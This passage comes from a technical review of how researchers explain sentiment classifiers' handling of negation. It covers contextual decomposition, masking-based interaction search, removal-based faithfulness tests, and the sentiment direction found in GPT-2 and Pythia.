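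The parts always add up to the network's actual output, but so would many other divisions. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on the method, calls it an approximation and identifies the division of credit between a phrase and its interactions as a source of error.

In *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) extended the method to convolutional networks and changed two of its rules because the original ones worked poorly in deep image classifiers. They divided each bias between β and γ in proportion to the size of the two parts. They also credited the phrase with the squashing function's output for β alone. In the one-unit example, the second rule would increase the share of "good" in the new content from 0.48 to tanh(1) = 0.76 and leave the total unchanged.

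The hierarchical version starts from single words and keeps adding neighbouring words, beginning where the score changes most. In "not very good", for example, "very" strengthens "good", and "not" then makes the phrase negative. The method scores each addition by subtracting the old phrase's score from the new one's. Unlike the interaction in the negation experiment, this difference includes the added word's own sentiment, so a word with strong sentiment can rank highly without interacting with the rest of the phrase.

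The hierarchy can help locate errors. In one misclassified SST sentence, the LSTM correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The score became wrongly positive only when the two parts were joined, so the network had handled the negation but not the contrast between the parts.

Singh and colleagues also asked eleven graduate students to use such explanations to pick the more accurate of two SST models. The students did better than chance only with the hierarchical version and with plain contextual decomposition, and the difference between those two was not significant. For text, the study therefore gives little evidence that the hierarchy itself helps.

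### From LSTMs to BERT

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, objected that the score of a phrase still depends on its context. In the one-unit example, "good" contributes 0.48 to the new content after "not" but would contribute 0.76 without it. The score of "good" therefore already includes part of the effect of "not", so subtracting that score also subtracts part of the effect. They argue that an interaction should compare the score of the combined phrase with the score of each part by itself.

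Their solution is to average the phrase's effect over 20 replacements for the ten words around it, generated by a language model. For "good" in "not good", most replacements would not contain "not", so the average should reflect the usual effect of "good". One version applies this averaging inside contextual decomposition. A simpler version erases the phrase in each of the 20 contexts and averages the changes in the output, which takes 40 runs of the model per phrase. Measuring one negation interaction this way requires three phrase scores, or 120 runs. A single contextual decomposition takes about as much computation as one run.

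Jin and colleagues tested these methods on an LSTM and on BERT after training both on SST sentences without the phrase labels. They then measured the correlation between each method's phrase scores and the human labels:

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Input erasure | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Rules of the hierarchical version | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Contextual decomposition, varied contexts | 0.57 | 0.60 |
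| Input erasure, varied contexts | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Plain contextual decomposition did no better than input erasure on the LSTM and worse on BERT. Changing the splitting rules reduced the correlation on the LSTM from 0.47 to 0.19. Varying the context helped both approaches, and on BERT the simple erasure method did better than decomposition.

The test covers all phrases, not just negated ones, and a method can do well on it without capturing interactions. A gradient-based method that only adds up word scores reached 0.60 on BERT. Agreement with human labels is also a weak test of whether a score describes the model.

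### Searching for interactions by masking many sets of words

All these methods need someone to choose the phrase. A long review contains too many combinations of words to test them all, since 1,000 words form about 500,000 pairs and more than 8 trillion groups of five. The masking method *SPEX* searches for the important groups without access to the model's internals.

The method writes the output as a sum with one coefficient for every possible group of words. In a text that consists only of "not good", the coefficient for the pair is

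¼ [*F*("not good") − *F*("good") − *F*("not") + *F*(empty)],

which is a quarter of the interaction, or −0.75 in the invented classifier of the opening section. In a longer text, the coefficient averages this quantity over all the ways of masking the other words. It therefore does not depend on one particular context.

Since only a few coefficients are large, the method can take its masks from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. The pattern of changes in the output then identifies the group of words responsible. The method needs about 3 · 2⁸ · 5 · log₂ *n* runs for a text of *n* words, which is roughly 25,000 runs for 100 words and 38,000 for 1,000.

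The paper's running example is "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" each a positive score, while *SPEX* finds a positive interaction between them. The sentiment experiment used DistilBERT and 160 reviews of 8 to about 2,000 words, nearly all from IMDB. The researchers masked random words and tested how well each explanation predicted the resulting logit. Across this task and two question-answering tasks, *SPEX* improved on word-by-word methods by up to about 20%.

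In another test, GPT-4o mini had to judge the statement "You should not pull the lever" in a puzzle where a trolley is heading away from the people on the track. It wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. The harmful interaction that the paper highlights joins both mentions of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever", but does not include "not". This suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

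In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) produced equally accurate explanations with about a tenth as many runs. They had found that when a large group of words interacts, smaller groups within it usually have noticeable effects too. This held for more than 80% of the relevant subgroups in 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They therefore trained decision trees, which build up combinations one word at a time, to predict the model's output on masked texts, and read the interactions from the trees.

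The experiments on IMDB reviews of 256 to 512 words used between about 4,000 and 37,000 masked versions of each review, depending on its length and the setting. The trees predicted DistilBERT's output better than a model that adds up word effects, and the difference grew with the number of masks. The speedup on this small model was only about threefold.

A complete reversal only partly fits the assumption about subgroups. Suppose the logit is +2 for "good", −2 for "not good", and 0 for "not" alone or neither word. Adding "good" raises the logit by 2 without "not" and lowers it by 2 with "not", so its average effect is zero. "Not" still has an average effect of −2, which the trees can use to find the pair. The trees did worse in simulations where the interactions weren't accompanied by smaller effects like this.

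The same search also works on a model's components. Butler and colleagues zero-ablated many sets of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on history questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more of the effect in the later layers. When they removed many heads at once, the model also stayed more accurate if they considered these interactions in choosing which heads to remove. Nobody in these studies used the search to look for heads that combine "not" with the word it negates.

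Neither paper reports its sentiment results separately for negated phrases, so "never fails" is only an illustration and doesn't establish a success rate. The random masks in *ProxySPEX* also hide about half the words, so the scores describe how the classifier responds to fragments of a review.

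## What happens when the shortened sentence looks like no real sentence

A classifier can be very confident about a fragment that means nothing to a person. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* by removing words from a text until almost nothing remained. Their result casts doubt on leave-one-out scores, because each score depends on a prediction for a text with a word missing.

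### Reducing an input to one or two words

Feng and colleagues used a procedure they called input reduction, which relies on leave-one-out scores based on the probability of the predicted label. They removed the word with the lowest score, rescored the remaining words, and repeated this for as long as the prediction stayed the same. To save computation, they estimated the scores from gradients, which selected the same words for removal. They also followed up to five partly reduced versions at once to find the fewest words that preserved the prediction. Li and colleagues had instead searched for the fewest words whose removal changes the label.

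The three main experiments tested tasks other than sentiment analysis. In SQuAD, a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. The researchers shortened only the question or the hypothesis. They report "similar results" for sentiment analysis but give no figures.

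On average, between 1.5 and 2.3 words remained. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model gave the same correct answer with its confidence up from 0.78 to 0.91. Overall, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. People did much worse on the reduced inputs, even though the test used only examples that the models had answered correctly:

| Task | Words left | People's accuracy, full input | People's accuracy, reduced input | Words left after the repair | People's accuracy, reduced input after the repair |
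|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 4.97 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.50 | 76.4 | 27.7 | 2.20 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 1.50 | 55.4 | 52.7 | 2.20 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 1.50 | 76.2 | 60.6 | 2.20 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.1 | 40.6 | 2.87 | 51.9 |

(The lengths for SNLI are averages over all three classes, and the SQuAD accuracies are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers.)

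The repair in the last two columns is a further round of training that raises the probability of the correct label on normal examples and the entropy of the output on reduced ones. Entropy is highest when a model assigns every answer the same probability, so the training rewards uncertainty about fragments. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. After this training, the Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?". Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect. The repair is partial, since SNLI hypotheses still shrank to about two words, and people's accuracy on the entailment examples was no better than guessing among three labels.

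The original result is less alarming than it looks for two reasons. The search keeps only fragments that leave the model's prediction unchanged, so we can infer little from it about typical fragments. Also, a single word can be real evidence in these datasets. Feng and colleagues note that SNLI hypotheses contain accidental clues that let a model learn to guess the label without the premise.

### Why this weakens a leave-one-out score

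A small leave-one-out score may mean that the prediction did not need the word, or that the model stays confident whatever text it gets. In one SQuAD example, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" and the paragraph named the practice grounds of two teams. "Broncos" had the lowest importance of all the words, and the model still answered correctly without it. Feng and colleagues attribute the low score to the model's neglect of the word, not to a fault in the score.

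They consider the score misleading when the problem appears only after several removals. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, removing one supposedly unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, warn of the opposite error. Networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, so any damage to a sentence can make an unimportant token look important. Their example is "It's also, clearly, great fun.", which a classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.979. Overwriting the second comma with a padding symbol lowered this to 0.890. Damage can therefore make an importance score too high or too low, so there is no simple way to correct for it.

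In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that a score is unambiguous for one particular trained model, since it measures how the output changed when the experimenter changed the text. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then scores each word by replacing it with BERT's mask token, the symbol for a hidden word. Every score then depends on the prediction for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the sentiment training. The random starting weights and the training settings largely determine that prediction, so they also affect every score.

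### Unequal conditions for "not" and "good"

Deleting "not" from "this is not good" leaves an ordinary sentence, "this is good", but deleting "good" leaves the fragment "this is not". The leave-one-out score for "not" therefore compares two ordinary sentences, while the score for "good" depends on how the classifier happens to handle a fragment.

Imagine three copies of the invented classifier from the opening section, trained from different random starting weights. All three give the positive label a logit of −1.5 for "this is not good", +2 for "this is good" and 0 for "this is". They differ only on the fragment "this is not":

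| Logit for "this is not" | Score for "not" | Score for "good" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −3.5 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| +0.5 | −3.5 | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| −1.4 | −3.5 | −0.1 | −2.1 |

The three copies behave identically on complete sentences, but the score for "good" varies among them by a factor of 20. The interaction also varies, because two of the four texts used to compute it are fragments.

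The problem should be smaller for classifiers trained on SST phrases, many of which are fragments, than for classifiers trained only on whole reviews.

An experimenter can also avoid fragments by swapping words instead of deleting them. "This is not good", "this is also good", "this is not French" and "this is also French" are all ordinary sentences, and the interaction formula applies to their four logits as before. The result depends on the choice of "also" and "French", so the experiment needs many different swaps.

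### Mask tokens and zero vectors

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, ten times each on a two-class version of SST and on SNLI, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured accuracy. Because every method removed the same words, they attributed differences in accuracy to how unnatural the resulting inputs were.

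Using the mask token or blocking attention to the removed words worked best. On the sentiment data, replacing a word with a vector of zeros in BERT was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask token, and deleting words in RoBERTa was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention to them. The choice may matter less in older networks, since Arras and colleagues got similar results from deletion and zero vectors with their LSTM.

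Averaging over likely substitutes was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method, but accuracy is a doubtful measure of naturalness here. If a language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull" where the review had "great", the new sentence is natural, and a good classifier should change its answer.

### Averaging over likely substitutes

Kim and colleagues proposed this averaging, which they call input marginalisation, as a way to avoid damaged sentences. They hide a word and ask BERT which words could stand in its place. The classifier then scores the sentence with each substitute *v*, and a weighted average replaces the prediction for the damaged text:

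*p*(*y* | *x*₋*ᵢ*) = Σ*ᵥ* *p*(*y* | *x*₋*ᵢ*, *v*) · *p*(*v* | *x*₋*ᵢ*).

Here *y* is the label, *x*₋*ᵢ* is the text without word *i*, and the last factor is BERT's likelihood for the substitute. The original word's importance is the log-odds of the label for the full sentence minus the log-odds of this average, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)). BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, but ignoring those with a likelihood below 0.00001 left about 791 per position and barely changed the scores.

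On SST, neutral words received an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 when the researchers replaced words with the padding symbol. This suggests that averaging removes some of the importance falsely assigned to commas and similar words.

It does not remove sentiment from the gap, however. Among BERT's substitutes for the comma in "clearly, great fun" was "not", with a likelihood of 0.002, and it reduced the positive probability to 0.457. After "not", many likely substitutes for "good" are themselves sentiment words. Here is an invented example for "this is not ___":

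| Substitute | Likelihood | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| funny | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| bad | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| here | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The weighted average is 0.70. The log-odds are 2.19 for the original sentence and 1.22 for the average, so "good" scores +0.97 for the negative label. This score compares "good" with the other words a reviewer might have written after "not". It does not measure how the sentence would read with no sentiment word, though most people would expect it to.

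The score also depends on how easy the word is to guess. If BERT gives "good" a likelihood of 0.90 and the other three words split the remaining 0.10 in the same proportions as before, the score drops to 0.22, even though the classifier is the same.

### Training the classifier on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues recommend changing the classifier instead. During training, they add a second copy of each text, with the original label but most of its words removed at random, so that incomplete texts are no longer unfamiliar. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. In a test with BERT on SNLI, accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement hardly mattered any more. They did not run this comparison on sentiment data.

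For negation, the method has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. Keeping two of the four words in "this is not good" gives six possible copies. Two of them, "this good" and "is good", contain "good" without "not" but are still labelled "negative". If the researcher deletes the other words, the classifier learns from praise labelled as criticism. Replacing them with a mask token is safer because the token shows that a word is missing, and the classifier can learn that the word may have been a negator. Even then, training on these copies changes how the classifier treats "good", so the scores describe a different model from the one the researcher set out to explain.

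### The case for plain deletion

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) tested input marginalisation on BERT classifiers and found no evidence that it works better than deleting the word.

One problem with averaging over BERT's guesses is that a word's score depends on how easy the word is to guess. In a film review that contains "a good stepping stone", BERT predicts the hidden word "stepping" with a probability of 0.98. The average is then almost entirely the original sentence, so "stepping" gets a score near zero in every classifier. The score stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's last layer random weights. This problem is common, because BERT guessed the hidden word correctly about 49% of the time on SST.

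Deleting one word does little damage. It lowered accuracy on SST sentences by 3.52 points, from 87.83%, while replacing the word with a BERT substitute lowered it by 2.20 points. LIME masks many random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. It removes about half the words each time, and accuracy on the masked texts fell by 16.38 points. More natural substitutes helped LIME on some tests, which supports the idea that the damage grows with the number of missing words.

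This is good evidence against using input marginalisation for single words, but weaker evidence that leave-one-out scores are sound for negation. The 3.52 points are an average over all words, most of which matter little to sentiment, and they count changed labels, not errors in the scores. In the earlier table, a classifier would label "this is not" as "negative" in both rows other than the one with a logit of +0.5, yet the scores for "good" would differ tenfold between those two rows. The classifier had also trained on SST phrases, so it had already seen fragments.

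### Grading explanations by removing words

Researchers usually compare scoring methods by removing the words each method ranks highest and measuring how much the prediction worsens. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) ran an earlier version of the deletion test already described for the bidirectional LSTM. They took 1,849 SST sentences of at least ten words and set the vectors of up to five words in each to zero.

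LRP did best in the deletion test on both correctly classified and misclassified sentences. On the misclassified sentences, ranking words by squared gradient did worse than deleting them at random, because the words with the lowest squared gradients are those with no influence, not those that oppose the label. In the heatmaps, the relevance of "n't" and "not" changed sign depending on the next word. Both counted towards "very negative" before "funny" or "good" and against it before "waste" or "horrible". The deletion test has no separate result for negators, so it does not test this pattern.

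DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the idea into two standard measures. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability of the predicted label for the text *x*, and let *r* be the words that an explanation highlights. Then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should hurt the prediction, and sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should be enough to reproduce it. For methods that score every word, each measure is averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

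The two measures can disagree about negation. In the invented classifier, the probability of "negative" is 0.82 for "this is not good", 0.12 when "good" is present without "not", 0.62 when "not" is present without "good", and 0.50 without either. "This" and "is" have no effect. Four possible explanations then score as follows:

| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
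|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.82 − 0.12 = 0.70 | 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20 |
| "good" | 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20 | 0.82 − 0.12 = 0.70 |
| "this", "not" | 0.82 − 0.12 = 0.70 | 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20 |
| "not", "good" | 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 | 0.82 − 0.82 = 0 |

Highlighting "this" and "not" scores better on comprehensiveness than highlighting "not good", even though "this" has no effect on the sentiment. This is because removing "not good" leaves a neutral text, while removing only "not" leaves praise. The whole phrase correctly scores better on sufficiency. A method that highlights complete negated phrases can therefore score worse on comprehensiveness than one that highlights "not" without the word it negates.

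### Why removal tests favour removal methods

When an explanation highlights a single word, its comprehensiveness equals that word's leave-one-out score on the probability scale. A method that ranks words by this score will therefore find the one-word explanation with the highest comprehensiveness, as long as the test removes words in the same way. If removing a comma changes the classifier's output too much, both the method and the test give the comma too high a score.

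Pham and colleagues demonstrated this bias on SST. They removed up to 20% of the words, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence. A smaller area means a better ranking. One test deleted the words and the other replaced them with BERT's top substitute:

| How the method scores a word | Test deletes words | Test uses BERT substitutes |
|---|---|---|
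| Deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 |
| Padding symbol | 0.437 | 0.497 |
| Unknown-word symbol | 0.446 | 0.505 |
| Input marginalisation | 0.473 | 0.492 |

Each test favours the method that alters the input in the same way. Deletion ranks first when the test deletes words and last when it substitutes them, and the order is reversed for input marginalisation. Kim and colleagues had used a test with BERT substitutes to show that input marginalisation, their own method, was better. In principle, the same bias affects comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

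Pham and colleagues therefore also removed the top-ranked words from every training and test example and trained a new classifier on the rest. Removing the top 10% of words lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6% when the words were ranked by deletion, and to 76.2% when they were ranked by input marginalisation. Removing 10% at random lowered it to 89.2%. The two methods did not differ significantly when larger shares were removed or when BERT's substitutes replaced the words. Retraining makes the shortened texts familiar to the classifier. But as with the deleted sentiment neuron, the results show how well a new classifier can do without the words, which doesn't establish how the original classifier used them.

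On the film reviews in *ERASER*, LIME had the best comprehensiveness, scoring 0.187 compared with 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random scores. It also had the best sufficiency, though it agreed less with human highlighting than gradients or attention did. LIME removes words, as these tests do, and that similarity may explain part of its lead. DeYoung and colleagues called it an open question how to measure faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the model relied on.

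Hase and colleagues optimised for the test directly, using a random search that tried many sets of words and kept the one with the best score. This search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Training the classifiers on incomplete texts then lowered the search's comprehensiveness by up to 24 points. Much of a high score can thus come from the classifier's extreme outputs on unfamiliar text, which a search can exploit.

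### Removal tests for large language models

The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) calls comprehensiveness and sufficiency "widely adopted". *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses both to test whether removing attention layers from a large language model makes explanations of its answers less faithful. It generates the explanations with LIME and Kernel SHAP, partly because such methods tend to do well on faithfulness tests. Kernel SHAP also works by masking parts of the input, so the choice of methods may bias these results in the same way as earlier ones.

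The strongest recent criticism comes from the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which argues that these tests are unsuitable for large language models. A language model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training, or it may refuse to answer when the text becomes unnatural. For example, a model asked about a review of a famous film could rely on the film's reputation and give the same answer with or without "not". A score near zero for "not" would be correct, but it would not show how the model handles negation. A refusal is worse, because the test may record it as a large effect of the missing word. The paper also warns that rewritten inputs can contain patterns that a model exploits. These arguments do not establish how often such problems occur.

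*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, calls the consistency between tests questionable. It cites a finding that the explanations that score best on one measure, the fraction of words one must remove to change the decision, may score worst on sufficiency. This can happen without any fault in the model. In the "not good" example, removing only "not" flips the label, but keeping only "not" does not reproduce the original confidence.

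*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) checked its measures against an independent standard, which few of these studies do. It examined the reasoning that language models write before an answer, rather than the words of the input, and compared two models when other evidence had already established which was more faithful. Measures based on gradients and on entropy put the two models in the expected order. A measure of whether the reasoning was necessary, which blocked attention to parts of the text, showed a significant difference in the wrong direction. This is a single comparison on a different kind of text, but it shows that a removal test can give a statistically significant result that is wrong.

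Better controls can remove some of the problems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) removes the same number of tokens for every method it compares, adds a baseline that removes equally many at random, and counts changed predictions instead of changes in probability. The random baseline helps separate the effect of the chosen words from the effect of damaging the text. It does not make the conditions equal for "not" and "good", because random removal also leaves a proper sentence when it deletes "not" and a fragment when it deletes "good".

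## The sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia

An experimenter can avoid damaging sentences by removing sentiment from the model's internal vectors instead of from the text. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Curt Tigges, Oskar Hollinsworth, Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda looked for a single direction that separates positive from negative text in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformers that predict the next token. When they removed this direction from a Pythia model, it lost most of its ability to classify film reviews. They also followed 27 negated words through the layers of GPT-2 small, and most of the words moved from one side of the sentiment scale to the other. Both families are old, and very small by the standards of 2026.

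### Finding the direction

Tigges and colleagues built their training sentences from one template: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Each sentence had either two positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or two negative ones, such as "horrible" and "hated". They recorded the model's vector at the adjective in each layer and kept the verbs for testing. About 60 adjectives were enough to fit a direction, and they compared five ways of doing it:

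| Method | How it chooses the direction | Template answers flipped | SST answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Subtracts the average negative vector from the average positive one | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | Sorts the vectors into two clusters without using the labels, then joins the cluster centres | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Logistic regression | Uses the weights of a classifier trained to separate the two groups | 86.4% | 16.8% |
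| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Takes the line along which the vectors vary most, without using the labels | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Adjusts the direction until swapping values along it changes the model's answer as much as possible | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random direction | Ignores the data | 0% | 0.6% |

The last two columns come from a form of activation patching in Pythia-1.4b that exchanges only one component of a vector. Take two texts of equal length and opposite sentiment, with vectors *x* and *x*′, and a direction *d* of length 1. The patched vector is

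*x* − (*x*·*d*)*d* + (*x*′·*d*)*d*,

so the model keeps everything about the first text except its position along *d*, which now comes from the second. An answer flips if the model then prefers the opposite label. The SST test used 460 pairs of phrases that the model had classified correctly, and the table gives each method's best layer.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions are similar. Their cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, range from 0.73 to 0.99, compared with at most 0.02 for a random direction. The authors conclude that all five are noisy estimates of the same direction. However, on SST the DAS direction flips at least three times as many answers as any of the others.

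DAS has an advantage because it is trained directly on the effect of the patch. This also creates a risk, since the search may find a direction that changes the answer by a route the model does not normally use. The paper warns that DAS may overfit a dataset or produce unusual internal vectors. A random direction is a weak control for this, because it was not optimised. Still, DAS learned its direction from template adjectives, so the 53.5% on real review phrases is not just a result of fitting the test data.

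Other tests support the claim that the direction represents sentiment. GPT-4 judged the sentiment of the tokens furthest along it in ordinary web text, and agreed with the direction's sign in 78–89% of cases, depending on the method. When GPT-2 small continued a positive review, adding larger negative multiples of the direction made its sentences steadily more negative. The direction worked best on SST in the middle layers. If it stored only the dictionary sentiment of individual words, it would probably work best near the input.

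One dimension also seems to be enough. Running DAS with two dimensions reduced the share of flipped SST answers to 49.0%, and three reduced it to 39.4%, though the logit difference on the templates barely changed.

### Removing one component of a vector

Directional ablation replaces *x* with *x* − (*x*·*d*)*d*, the subtraction described in the opening section. This is the patching formula without its last term. The paper calls *x*·*d*, the vector's position along the sentiment direction, its sentiment activation.

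Take a model whose vectors have only two numbers, with *d* = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose it represents "a great film" as (7, 1) and "an awful film" as (1, −7). The sentiment activations are 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 and 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 7 = −5. The ablated vectors are

(7, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3)

(1, −7) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3).

The two phrases are now identical, and only what they had in common remains, such as being strong opinions about a film. Zeroing either hidden unit alone would not make them identical. If the second number is set to zero, the first is still 7 for "great" and 1 for "awful", and if the first is set to zero, the second is still 1 and −7. A direction can therefore matter even when no single unit does, whereas Radford and colleagues found a single unit that tracked sentiment.

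### Removing sentiment from Pythia-2.8b

For the main ablation test, Tigges and colleagues added "Review Sentiment:" to SST sentences and checked whether Pythia-2.8b gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". They required the answer to be among the model's ten most likely next tokens. They kept only sentences that the model classified correctly and that contained at least one comma, so accuracy before ablation was 100%.

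| Intervention | Fall in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction removed at every token | 71% | 62% |
| Random directions removed at every token | less than 1% | changed by less than 1% |
| Sentiment direction removed at commas only | 18% | 82% |
| Whole vector at each comma replaced by the average comma vector | 17% | 81% |

The researchers found the direction with DAS and removed it in every layer. They also removed random directions, which is an important control because the sample included only reviews the model had initially classified correctly, so any disturbance could only lower accuracy. Removing a random direction hardly lowered it.

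The paper's abstract gives different percentages for the same experiment, 76% and 36%, because it reports the drop in accuracy as a share of the model's advantage over guessing. Guessing between two labels is right half the time, so the intact model's 100% accuracy was 50 points above chance. Removing the direction everywhere lowered accuracy by 38 points, and 38/50 is 76%. Removing it at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, and 18/50 is 36%. The abstract's description of the second figure as "nearly half" of the first is correct, since 18/38 is 47%.

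The commas' share is smaller when measured by logit difference: 18/71, or about a quarter. Accuracy changes only when a review crosses the line between the two labels, so a small shift can flip many reviews that were already close to it. Neither ratio is a true share, because the effects of removing sentiment at commas and at all other positions need not add up to the effect of removing it everywhere, for the same reason that the scores of "not" and "good" do not add up to the score of "not good".

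Completely removing the sentiment direction left accuracy about 12 points above chance. Some sentiment information may therefore lie along other directions, as the information did in the sequence models studied in *Refit the Probe*.

### Why a comma matters

Although a comma has no sentiment of its own, a transformer like Pythia processes text from left to right, so an attention head at the comma can copy information from the phrase before it. Later positions can then get that information from the comma instead of the phrase. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarisation motif. The two comma experiments in the table fit this account. Removing only the sentiment direction from the comma vectors did about as much damage as overwriting the vectors entirely, which suggests that sentiment is most of what the commas contributed to this task.

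A second experiment compared commas with the words before them. Pythia-2.8b was given short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and had to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous" about a gala. The researchers patched in values from the story with the preferences reversed. They held the attention weights fixed so that attention could not shift away from the patched positions. Patching the whole phrases, commas included, reduced the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and patching only the commas reduced it by 37%.

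Sentiment stored at punctuation also became more important as more text followed it. The researchers inserted irrelevant text, such as a sentence about a red hat, after each preference, and measured the effect of patching the full stop relative to the effect of patching the phrase before it. This ratio was 0.29 with no inserted text, 0.63 with 10 tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. A long review contains many punctuation marks where a model can store sentiment.

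Models can also store sentiment at words rather than punctuation. On the template sentences, GPT-2 small used nine attention heads, some of which wrote sentiment to the second "movie", where later heads read it. Patching this set of heads at the adjective and verb flipped 97% of answers when the researchers exchanged all directions, and 58.3% when they exchanged only the sentiment direction.

These results imply that removing only the sentiment words can miss part of their effect, depending on where the removal takes place. Erasing "dreadful" from the text also removes the copy at the comma, because the model recomputes the comma's vector without the word. The leave-one-out score therefore covers the word's whole effect, including the part that passes through the comma. But overwriting the vector at "dreadful" halfway through the network, or stopping the last position from attending to it,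 leaves the copy in place. In the party experiment, patching only the words before the commas produced about half of the full effect, which shows how much such an intervention can miss.

Deleting a comma from the text is a poor test of whether the model stores sentiment there, because the model may use the next token instead. In a model that does store sentiment at commas, a comma's noticeable importance score may be partly real, although Kim and colleagues treated such a score as a sign that the damaged sentence had confused their classifier.

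The same caution applies to negators. A comma after "not good" can store the combined meaning of the two words because it follows both. Blanking "not" in a late layer may then leave the negative judgement in place. The SST test cannot show whether this happens, because it has no separate result for negated reviews.

### The change at a negated word

To study negation, Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, prompts such as "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I am not uncertain." They measured the sentiment activation at each word after every layer. The activations at "fail", "doubt" and "uncertain" started negative and became positive after a few layers.

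They then collected 27 examples of negation and compared the sentiment activation at the negated word in layers 1 and 10:

| Method used to find the direction | Words that changed sides | Median size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 96% (26 of 27) | 107% |
| K-means | 96% (26 of 27) | 69% |
| Mean difference | 89% (24 of 27) | 45% |
| Logistic regression | 100% (27 of 27) | 86% |
| PCA | 78% (21 of 27) | 44% |

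The last column is relative to the average activation. It presumably gives the word's final distance from the average as a percentage of its starting distance, so 100% would mean that the word ended equally far on the other side. If 100% meant only a return to the average, a median change of 45% would leave at least half the words short of the average, which is inconsistent with 89% of words changing sides.

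In GPT-2 small, the sentiment stored at the word itself changes after "not", which is closer to what one would expect of real negation than the convolutional filter of Jacovi and colleagues, where "good" kept the same score. Most of the median changes are below 100%, which would also fit the human judgement that "not terrible" is weaker praise than "good". But the size of the change ranges from 44% to 107% depending on the method, so it does not reliably measure how strongly the model reverses a word.

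The evidence has other gaps. The table has no figures for the same words without a negator, such as "You always fail", so it does not show how much of the change would have happened without one. This matters because the vector at "doubt" must also help predict the next word, so by layer 10 of 12 it may contain less about "doubt" and more about what follows. The layer-by-layer plots also apply a direction fitted in the first layer to all the later ones. Finally, the experiment only reads the activations and does not test whether restoring the original negative value at "doubt" changes the model's continuation.

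A few MLP neurons offer a hint of how the flip might work. The researchers selected neurons whose output points strongly along the sentiment direction and examined the texts that activate them. Besides the "hesitate" neuron and the neuron for negative words after contractions such as "didn't", both described earlier, they found one that responds strongly to "but" after "not bad" and another that seems to respond to "however" after something negative.

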